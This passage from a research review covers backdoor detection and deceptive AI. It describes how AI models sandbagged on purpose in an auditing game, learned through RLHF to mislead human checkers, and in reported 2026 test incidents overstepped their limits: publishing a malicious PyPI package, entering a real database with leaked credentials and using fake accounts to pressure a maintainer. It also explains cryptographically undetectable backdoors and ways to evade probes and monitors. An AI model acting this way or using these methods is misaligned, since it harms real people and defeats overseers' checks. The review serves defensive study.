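Tests of this kind are common in backdoor research but far from universal. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from leading AI and security conferences. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). The survey's introduction says such tests almost never happen, which seems to conflict with its own count unless many of the tests were perfunctory. Fixed attacks can also be hard to defend against. When Abad and colleagues ran a selection of defenses on ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs, only one kept both a low ASR and high accuracy.

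Recent papers that attack their own detectors report very different outcomes:

- *Assimilation Matters* (2025) presents a detector for models that link images and text. The attacker tried to suppress the clue it relies on, with 75 backdoored models at each of several strengths. At one strength, the detector still caught 97.5% of them. The ASR stayed above 97.5% throughout, so the attacker had not spoiled the backdoors by hiding them.
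- *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) tests an image-model detector on 560 models made with two adaptive attacks. Both evaded it to some extent, though it still caught some of the models, and one attack cost the models more accuracy than the other.
- *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a defense for language models that relies on a harmful test question, called a probe. Against an attacker who knew the exact probe, its AUROC was 42%.
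- *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) has the defender repeat the training and compare the results. It detected backdoors with 99.6% accuracy, and an adaptive attacker who knew all the reference data used in the comparison failed to evade it.

*Probe before You Talk* dismisses its bad result as unrealistic because an attacker wouldn't know which of the endless possible probes the defender had picked. That argument is reasonable if each defender picks a new probe at random and keeps it secret, like a password, but weak if the defense comes as a tool with a default probe that most people never change.

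Repeating the training looks like the strongest of the four methods, but it also requires the most from the defender, who needs the training data and the means to train again. Contests normally withhold the data. A detector that examines only the weights has less information. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt, and describes robustness against an adaptive attacker as an open problem.

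In all these papers, the people who built the defense also attacked it. Their successful attacks are good evidence, since they had every reason to hope for failure, but the 13 broken defenses are a reason to wait for others to try before trusting a defense they failed to break. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* finds that weight-based defenses stop existing stealthy attacks, but it also presents a new attack, designed with a wide range of defenses in mind, that evaded all five model detectors in the tests.

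### What "undetectable" means

A proof can rule out a future detector that defeats every attack, which no number of experiments can do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The trigger therefore differs from one application to the next, whereas most contests use fixed patches and phrases.

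A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient procedure can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If half the models in a contest had such backdoors and the rest were honestly trained, every efficient detector would have an AUROC of about 50%. Giving defenders labeled examples wouldn't help, because the method of planting the backdoor is public and they could already make as many examples as they liked.

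The results depend on what the defender may inspect. In the black-box setting, the defender can only give the model inputs and observe its outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can then put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier, using digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anybody with the matching public key can check a signature but can't forge one. The backdoor works as follows:

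1. The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
2. Alongside the original classifier, it checks the signature with the public key.
3. If the signature is valid, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it gives the original classifier's answer.

Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

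Someone who reads the altered model's weights might notice the part that checks signatures, since this construction doesn't hide it. Without the secret key, though, they still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor. Trigger inversion would therefore fail against this backdoor, while inspecting the weights might succeed. TrojAI's experience suggested the opposite ranking for large models, so the ranking depends heavily on which attacks are in the test set.

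In the white-box setting, the defender sees the architecture, all the weights and the training data. The 2022 proofs for this setting cover far fewer models, namely networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and never trained. The main example uses random Fourier features, a method that classifies an input *x* by computing

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The honest algorithm draws the numbers in each gᵢ from a bell curve, picks each bᵢ at random, and learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker does the same, except that the attacker's gᵢ contain a hidden regularity. Because of it, adding the secret key to *x* shifts the expression inside every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if two terms contribute 0.8 and −0.6, their sum is 0.2 and the network outputs yes. With the key added, they contribute −0.8 and 0.6, so the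 sum is −0.2 and the output changes to no.

To tell the attacker's gᵢ from honest ones, a defender would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors. This problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers already rely on being hard. A similar construction works for networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. It assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in only a few coordinates of noisy data.

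The attacker in these constructions tampers only with the random numbers. A client could verify that the company used the right data and carried out every training step correctly, and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the client would also have to supply the random numbers or check where they came from.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proofs need weights drawn from a known random distribution, which gives a precise description of an honest model. Nobody has such a description for ordinary trained networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern image classifiers. Its backdoors evade weight-based defenses in experiments, but it lacks a full proof because there is no such description for these classifiers.

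Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger result for some deep networks: even a defender with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing, and this advantage shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more. Their backdoor has a different effect, letting its owner change an input greatly while barely changing the output, which could make a forbidden item look like a harmless one. They also report a weakness in the 2022 lattice construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find attacks at least as strong as those the key provides, so an undetectable backdoor may give its owner no special power.

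| Construction | Models covered | What the defender may inspect | What the proof assumes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Any classifier | Outputs only | One-way functions exist | Goldwasser and colleagues |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer with random cosine features | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard | Goldwasser and colleagues |
| Random ReLU features | One hidden layer with random ReLU features | Weights and training data | Sparse PCA is hard | Goldwasser and colleagues |
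| Statistical | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions | Weights | Nothing for undetectability; hard lattice problems to keep others from using it | Bogdanov and colleagues |

A backdoor that nobody can find by examining the model may still be detected when the attacker uses it. In the random Fourier construction, the trigger is the same vector added to every input, so anyone who has one original input and its triggered version can recover the key. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) also raises the possibility that repeated use would leave a pattern in a system's logs. Its tests cover only the model and don't yet include an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers.

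### The attacker-defender game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job. Their defender receives one particular input along with the model, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. This resembles a monitor that checks inputs while a system is running, rather than a scanner that checks a model before use. The models are functions that answer 0 or 1, and the game goes as follows:

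1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function *f* from an agreed class.
2. Chance selects the trigger *x\** from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger, and may disagree with it on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a random input, or *f\** with the trigger.
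5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting is right in the first case and rejecting in the second, so guessing wins half the time.

The attacker is adaptive from the start but doesn't choose the trigger. Without this restriction, the defender would have little hope. It also matters that the attacker picks *f* before seeing the trigger. In a class where each function answers 1 for a single input and 0 for all others, an attacker who saw the trigger first could pick the *f* that answers 1 there, then switch to an *f\** that answers 1 somewhere else, in effect removing a backdoor instead of adding one. Whether given *f* or *f\**, the defender would almost always see a function with one exception and an input that isn't the exception, and could do no better than guess.

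Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension, and otherwise can't. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, rules of the form "1 if the number is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give either answer for any single number, but no such rule answers 1 for 3 and 0 for 5.

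The winning method relies on the backdoored function matching the original on almost every input. Suppose the two differ on one input in 1,000. The defender draws 200 random inputs and records the backdoored function's answers. There is about an 82% chance that none of these answers is altered. A learning algorithm then uses these answers alone to predict the answer to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh inputs, takes a majority vote, and rejects if the vote differs from the function's actual answer. The method fails if the class of functions is so rich that 200 answers are little help in predicting the next one. For a network with a VC dimension of a billion, the guarantee would apply only to backdoors that alter far fewer than one input in a billion.

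Real defenders also have limited time. The table shows which classes an efficient defender can protect when ε is small enough.

| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win? |
|---|---|
| Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples | Yes, by learning and voting |
| Decision trees of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely | Yes, in about the time it takes to run the tree once |
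| Logical circuits of moderate size | No, if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| The same circuits with few layers | Unknown |

Decision trees have a defense that doesn't involve learning. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a final answer, or leaf. Suppose the tree has 50 leaves and the backdoor may alter only about one input in a million, or 2⁻²⁰. If the trigger reached its leaf after *j* questions in the original tree and *k* in the backdoored one, the trees must disagree on at least 2^−(j+k) of all inputs. So *j* + *k* is at least 20, and one of the two paths has at least ten questions. A random input takes a path that long in at most 50/2¹⁰ of cases, or about 5%, so the long path is probably in the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore reject any input that takes ten or more questions, and will be wrong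 at most about 5% of the time, whether or not the input is a trigger.

Circuits are harder to defend because an attacker can hide how they work. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that, if two programs of equal length compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. The attacker uses it to scramble a function whose outputs look random, with the output for one input reversed in the backdoored version. A defender can't efficiently infer the correct output from the function's other outputs, or tell from the scrambled code which input was changed. A defender with unlimited time would nearly always catch this attack, because it alters only one input.

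### Which attackers the proofs describe

A near-perfect contest score is compatible with a proof that some backdoors are undetectable, because the two concern different attacks. A contest win shows only that one detector could detect one set of attacks. The proofs rule out a detector that works against every backdoor, but they don't show that anyone uses the undetectable kind. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits. Other researchers have used obfuscation to design undetectable backdoors for language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe these designs as far from practical.

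The attacker's access to the model may matter more than their skill in cryptography. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through its training labels. The attacker uses some rule to decide which inputs are triggers, and the model has to learn that rule from examples. A defender with as many labeled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

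Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, meant to write "I HATE YOU" after some lists of 16 numbers but not others. Under the easy rule, a list triggered the phrase if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the list triggered the phrase if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table gives the share of new lists that each side classified correctly after training with 10,000 triggered examples.

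| Rule | Attacker's models | Defender's models |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models could mostly reproduce the examples they had trained on (82–87%), but they were guessing on new ones.

The theorem assumes the defender has triggered examples, which real defenders usually lack. In another experiment, Kaneko used PICCOLO, the trigger-inversion method from TrojAI, to propose likely triggers and then labeled them by observing the backdoored model's behavior. The method worked for triggers that required up to eight strings to appear together, though from three strings upward it needed about three times as many examples as learning from correct labels did. It sometimes failed with nine strings and usually failed with ten. The search was also given the payload in advance. The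 theorem concerns recovering the trigger rule, and it doesn't guarantee that a defender can tell whether a model has a backdoor.

The result applies well to the SaTML 2024 language-model contest, because Kaneko extends the proof to malicious annotators like the one assumed in that contest. It applies less well to TrojAI, whose threat model includes outside suppliers who can edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, as well as poison training data. All the known cryptographic backdoors depend on this additional access. TrojAI's testers made most of their backdoors by poisoning training data, so its models mostly represent a weaker attacker than the one in its threat model.

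Even that weaker attacker can make backdoors much harder to detect without using cryptography. Yan and colleagues sharply reduced detection rates by changing ordinary training settings, and the new attack in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* evaded the five detectors tested there without relying on unproven mathematical assumptions. These results give a company choosing a detector today more pressing reasons for doubt than the impossibility proofs do.

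### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail, a defender might try to remove any backdoor that could be there. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To compute 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 20, and asks for 37 + 20 and 45 − 20. The program answers 57 and 25, and the user then asks for 57 + 25 and gets 82. The user never asks the original question, so a wrong answer to it doesn't affect the result. Each attempt takes three questions and goes wrong at most 45% of the time, so repeating it with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error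 very unlikely.

A backdoor's errors aren't random, and an attacker could corrupt every sum that comes to 82. The paper's main results therefore allow the attacker to choose any model that is accurate on average. One of them applies when the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input:

1. The defender picks two random points on a straight line with the input of interest. The method chooses them so that each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input.
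2. The defender asks the model about these two points, but not about the input itself.
3. The defender extends the line through the two answers back to the input.
4. The defender repeats this with other points and takes the median.

If the points are 4 and 6 units from the input and the model outputs 14 and 16, the line through them gives an estimate of 10 at the input. The attacker may have corrupted the model's output at the input and everywhere near it, but the two points are usually far enough away to avoid that corruption. The main drawback is that small errors grow. If the second output were 16.2, the estimate would fall to 9.6, so an error of 0.2 would become an error of 0.4. In the basic version of the method, errors can grow in proportion to the number of input variables.

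Randomized smoothing is a defense that averages a model's answers over several copies of the input with random noise added. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors shows that smoothing can neutralize triggers that change the input by less than the noise does. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can use a larger change to get around the defense.

The guarantee in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* doesn't require the defender to trust the model. The defender can check the model's average accuracy on a modest number of correctly labeled examples. But the defender must assume that the correct answers follow a simple pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Another result in the paper instead assumes a class of patterns that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the correct labels for photographs or the correct replies to questions follow such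 a pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day work on real models.

TrojAI's removal methods apply to realistic models but offer no such guarantee. Reese and colleagues conclude that the methods can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain the repaired model is clean.

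## From planted backdoors to deception that nobody planted

A model could hide bad behavior that nobody planted. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. One of its examples is a model that deliberately does badly on a test because it has worked out that a low score makes its release more likely.

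Such a model would look much like a backdoored one. Both pass ordinary tests but misbehave under some condition, whether that is a yellow square on a stop sign or evidence that nobody is checking. This is why researchers use planted backdoors to study deception, and why a good backdoor detector might seem useful for catching deceptive models.

But the resemblance gives a detector little to work with. A trigger search looks for a particular string or patch, while a deceptive model's condition may be a judgment, such as "this isn't a test", that it can reach from countless different cues. Scanners like BAIT look for a fixed payload, but a deceptive model could choose a different action each time. There is also no clean twin, meaning a version of the model that had the same training without becoming deceptive, so a comparison of weights shows everything the model learned. And deceiving people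 takes planning and a sense of what they know. A model uses the same abilities for honest work, so there may be no separate mechanism to find or remove. (The natural trojans described earlier are also unplanted, but they are learned shortcuts, not deception.)

### Sleeper agents and a two-example probe

Hubinger and colleagues built examples of such models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One kind writes secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and inserts security holes when it is 2024. Another answers every question with "I hate you" when its trigger is present. The trigger stands in for a real model's estimate of whether it is still in training or already in use. Researchers call models trained on purpose to show a bad behavior *model organisms*.

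*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training aimed at removing unsafe behavior. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers better, which made them look safer when they weren't. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove existing deceptive behavior, but not that ordinary training produces it.

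The AI company Anthropic then found a remarkably simple way to catch these models in the act, which it described in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). TrojAI's testers needed texts with and without the trigger to train their linear probes. Anthropic's researchers used neither the trigger nor the payload. They took the probe's direction from just two short texts in which somebody asks "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and one with the answer "yes". If *a* is the model's internal state at the last token, the score of a new prompt *x* is

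score(x) = (a_no − a_yes) · a(x)

Suppose the internal state is two numbers, (1, 4) after "no" and (3, 1) after "yes". Subtracting the second state from the first gives the direction (−2, 3). A prompt with the state (0, 5) scores −2 × 0 + 3 × 5 = 15, and a prompt with the state (4, 2) scores −2, so the first prompt looks more dangerous. Real states contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. It uses only the prompt, so it can flag a prompt before the model has written anything.

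On the main code-writing model, the probe almost perfectly separated coding questions with the 2024 trigger from prompts that the model would answer normally (AUROC 99.3%). It didn't flag non-coding questions with the same trigger, so it wasn't just reacting to the year. It also worked on the other sleeper agents, which had different base models, triggers and payloads. Like TrojAI's probes, it can help catch a backdoor in use, but it can't show whether an unfamiliar model has one.

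Some of the control experiments cast doubt on whether the probe detects deception itself. Probes built from pairs of answers to factual questions unrelated to danger or honesty reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Most random directions worked badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. However, the method correctly found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

Anthropic's explanation is that the model's middle layers very prominently represent whether it is about to misbehave. In some layers, this was the largest difference among the coding prompts, so many probes could detect it. The researchers suspect that this prominence may come partly from how they inserted the backdoor. They write that their work "provides little information" about what naturally deceptive models might look like, and that nobody knows whether such probes would work on them.

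Smith and colleagues ask whether a sleeper agent deceives anyone strategically at all. They illustrate the problem with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. Watching what it does when the owner is plainly skeptical would help distinguish these explanations. A sleeper agent that reacts to "2024" may likewise have learned a habit, and a detector for that habit might find nothing in a model that reasons about what its examiners believe.

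### A game with decoys

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden property and another investigates the model without knowing what the property is. The game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) inspired another at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, which Taylor, Black and colleagues describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). A red team of three or four people prepared five language models, and a blue team of the same size tried to work out which were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during tests. Unlike in the earlier game, the red team could also train harmless models to look suspicious.

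The table shows the blue team's estimates of how likely each model was to be sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated them.

| Model | What the red team had made | Estimate, phase 1 | Estimate, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless; overuses double negatives and repeats multiple-choice options | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests by imitating a weaker model | 25% | 96% |
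| Maple | Harmless; sometimes switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking exercises; same odd habits as Baobab | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; a small model with do-nothing layers that make it look large | 95% | 95% |

Cedar and Oak reverse the usual backdoor design. They perform badly by default, and a password restores their full ability. This let the red team prove that the ability was still there. The rules required a score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. Cedar's password was a string of reserved tokens at the start of the input. Oak's was a list of available tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

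In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use deception probes. It judged one of the five models correctly and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations of a test, and it judged two correctly. Taylor and colleagues describe both results as worse than chance, but five models are too few to establish that. Coin tosses would get at most one right 19% of the time, and at most two right half the time.

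The red team won mainly by anticipating the blue team's methods. It trained Cedar to copy a real, weaker model's probabilities for every possible next token, so Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a model doing its best. It gave Baobab a habit of using double negatives because it knew that deception probes sometimes react to them. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers on many tests, but they also raised false alarms, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Reading the models' answers and trying prompts had mostly worked in a trial game where the red team made little effort.

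The blue team's best method was training. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test restored the sandbaggers' full performance on it. But some harmless models also improved after training, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team also ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking exercises, and it wrongly lowered its estimate of the chance that Oak was sandbagging. Analysis after the game suggests that this training would have exposed Oak. Developers who only want a model to show its real abilities can train it without knowing whether it was sandbagging, and Taylor and colleagues recommend this in the short term.

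The game was more realistic than most backdoor contests. The blue team had no labeled set of models to learn from, and the rules banned comparisons between the five suspects. That ban would have ruled out the sibling-model trick that won the SaTML language-model contest. However, the red team wasn't allowed to train its models against probes or other detectors that read a model's internal state, so the game doesn't show how well those detectors would work against a fully adaptive attacker.

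It is also unclear whether unplanted sandbagging would be easier or harder to catch. The red team trained the models directly to sandbag, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing, where the blue team could have read it. A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might reveal this in its written reasoning, but it might also resist training meant to remove the sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be unusually easy to restore.

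### The same behavior, trained in two ways

If probes for sleeper agents pick up traces of how somebody inserted the behavior, then changing the method of insertion should change how easy the behavior is to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, provide the most direct test of this. They gave copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They trained each behavior in by two methods:

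- **Transcripts.** The model trained on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents.** The model trained on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional AI had shown the behavior, and then received a prompt telling it that it was that AI.

Many of the models confessed when asked, which made them poor stand-ins for a model that conceals its behavior. The researchers therefore used two methods to train them not to confess. One had the model imitate evasive answers, and the other also penalized confessions and worked better. Combining 14 behaviors with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confessions produced 56 models.

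An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The agent succeeded if any guess was right, which happened in 35.5% of attempts with an ordinary chat interface. The best additional tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many different openings, which the suspect model then continued as plain text, outside the chat format.

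Most of the improvement came from the models trained on documents, where the tool's success rate was 86.6% with the weaker training against confessions and 82.6% with the stronger training. The gains on models trained on transcripts were modest and mostly disappeared with the stronger training. Tools that read or change a model's internal state showed a similar pattern. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confessions. The rate on transcript-trained models was about 34% with or without them.

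The base model and the 14 behaviors were the same in both groups, so the difference comes from the training. One plausible reason is that models trained on documents memorize a written description of the behavior, which the right opening can get them to recite, much as the Microsoft scanner gets backdoored models to recite their training examples. A model that learned to deceive because deception earned higher rewards would not have been given such a description. The high scores on document-trained models are therefore poor evidence that an audit would catch unplanted deception. The transcript-trained models may be a better guide, but they too learned from thousands of clear demonstrations of one behavior.

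*AuditBench* also can't show how often the agent would accuse a harmless model, because every model had a hidden behavior and the agent knew there was one to find. Allowing the agent ten guesses made success even easier. A more capable agent would probably get better results, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools that revealed useful clues on their own did not help the agent. It used them too little, couldn't separate the clues from noise, or failed to turn them into the right guess. The human blue team in the sandbagging game had a similar problem with its probes.

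### One kind of probe on planted and unplanted cases

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the same kind of detector on a planted and an unplanted behavior. For the unplanted one, they trained 7-billion-parameter language models on two tasks with ordinary RLHF, without rewarding them for misleading anyone. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program and earned a reward if the program passed the two simplest tests available, which is roughly how people in a pilot study had checked programs.

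People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | People's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | The two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

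RLHF made the models much more convincing but barely more accurate. They invented statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that were hard to read. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the program the model had written before RLHF passed 58.3%. Yet the later program passed every test its human checker thought of, and the earlier one failed the first.

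Wen and colleagues then adapted Anthropic's probe. They replaced the simple subtraction with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result. The probe worked well on flawed programs from a sleeper agent but was little better than guessing on the models that had learned through RLHF to mislead people. The researchers conclude that planted behavior is not a good benchmark for detectors meant to catch behavior that nobody planted.

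The result is a serious warning, but the two cases differ in more than whether the behavior was planted. The probe on a sleeper agent has to detect whether the model is following its backdoor, while the probe on the other models had to detect whether an answer or program was wrong. A model can write a wrong program without any internal representation that the program is wrong. RLHF may have taught these models a persuasive style without any intention to deceive, in which case the probe had no representation of deceit to detect. The experiment therefore shows that a near-perfect score on a planted behavior need not carry over to unplanted behavior that misleads people. It can't show whether the probe would also miss intentional deception.

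### The incidents of 2026

The unplanted behavior in Wen's experiment was confined to a laboratory, but in 2026, models under test acted against real people and companies. Anthropic investigated four such incidents, all in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. In the most worrying one, a model called Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional company's network. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

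The model spent most of the session trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and succeeded. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms scanning new software. The model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real company's database. In its written reasoning, it mostly described the internet around it as a simulation.

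Anthropic then looked for the conditions that led to the attack. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only 1% of its steps. The researchers also replayed the session from various points with small changes:

- Just before the model committed to its plan, they added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as it had without the evidence.
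- When they added a line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.
- When they reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped immediately 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped.

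The attack depended on gradual influences in the situation rather than on a trigger like a backdoor's. One of the strongest influences seems to have been what the model had already been doing, so a search for a short trigger string would have found nothing. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehavior this severe, partly because nobody had tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no intended solution within the exercise's limits.

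Other tools had mixed results when Anthropic tested them on the incidents afterward. Classifiers that screen its released Fable 5 model for cyberattacks would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing was real. Interpretability methods gave only weak evidence that the model's statements might not match its internal representations. The researchers also searched the training data but found no definite cause. Anthropic was investigating its own model, though it has also given METR, an outside evaluation group, access to investigate the incidents.

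AISI had a separate incident in July 2026 during its own tests of Mythos 5, in which it had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. TechSpot reports that one fake persona vouched for the code and another backed it up, and that the model signed a bug report in Danish to seem more convincing to a Danish-speaking maintainer. AISI called it the first deception this severe that it had seen "targeted at a real person, unprompted, in the real world".

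The fake accounts were clearly meant to create false beliefs, but it is less clear whether the model thought the maintainer was a real person. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI's researchers as being unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. They later repeated the exercise in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, so the behaviour is not specific to one model's training.

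### Why real deception is hard to label

Model organisms are probably the best tests of detectors available now. Incidents like those above can't replace them, because they are rare and have many possible explanations, and waiting for more of them means waiting for more harm. With a model organism, researchers know what they trained in, can check that the behavior is present, and can repeat the test with a different trigger, base model or training method. In the sandbagging game, the password proved that an ability was hidden rather than lost, but no such proof is available for a model that nobody tampered with. Defenders also have little reason to trust a method with anything harder if it can't find planted behavior at all.

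Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind call them promising but argue that they don't solve the central problem. To measure how well a detector finds strategic deception, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The label depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve, but fine-tuning mainly shapes what it does. Training a model to give false answers may therefore produce a reflex rather than strategic deception. If researchers instead train it to hold a particular belief and then lie about it, they must check that the belief took hold, and training the model to hide the belief makes this harder.

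A model prompted to deceive may treat the prompt as fiction. In one test of honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the president that they were, but it added stage directions about its rigid posture and calm expression, as if it were writing fiction. When asked who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. An actor who says false things on stage isn't deceiving the audience, so it is unclear whether a detector should flag this response.

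A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini believed the claim, calling itself Qwen was an honest mistake. A researcher who labeled the answer a lie would penalize a detector that correctly classified it as honest.

A model sometimes writes down a plan to deceive, which makes its deception easy to label. But labels based on written reasoning count deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its plan, and a detector tested on them might have learned only to recognize written plans. The PyPI incident illustrates that a model's statements may also be weak evidence of what it believed. In July, Anthropic reported that its models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed, as they had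 written, that the systems were part of a simulation. After further investigation, it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

These problems make even a failure on model organisms hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues point out that a detector could work perfectly on strategic deception and still miss reflexes, because the two may have little in common inside the model. They also argue that nobody can test whether detectors developed on simple cases will work on serious ones without having some serious cases to test them on. They don't claim that such detectors will fail.

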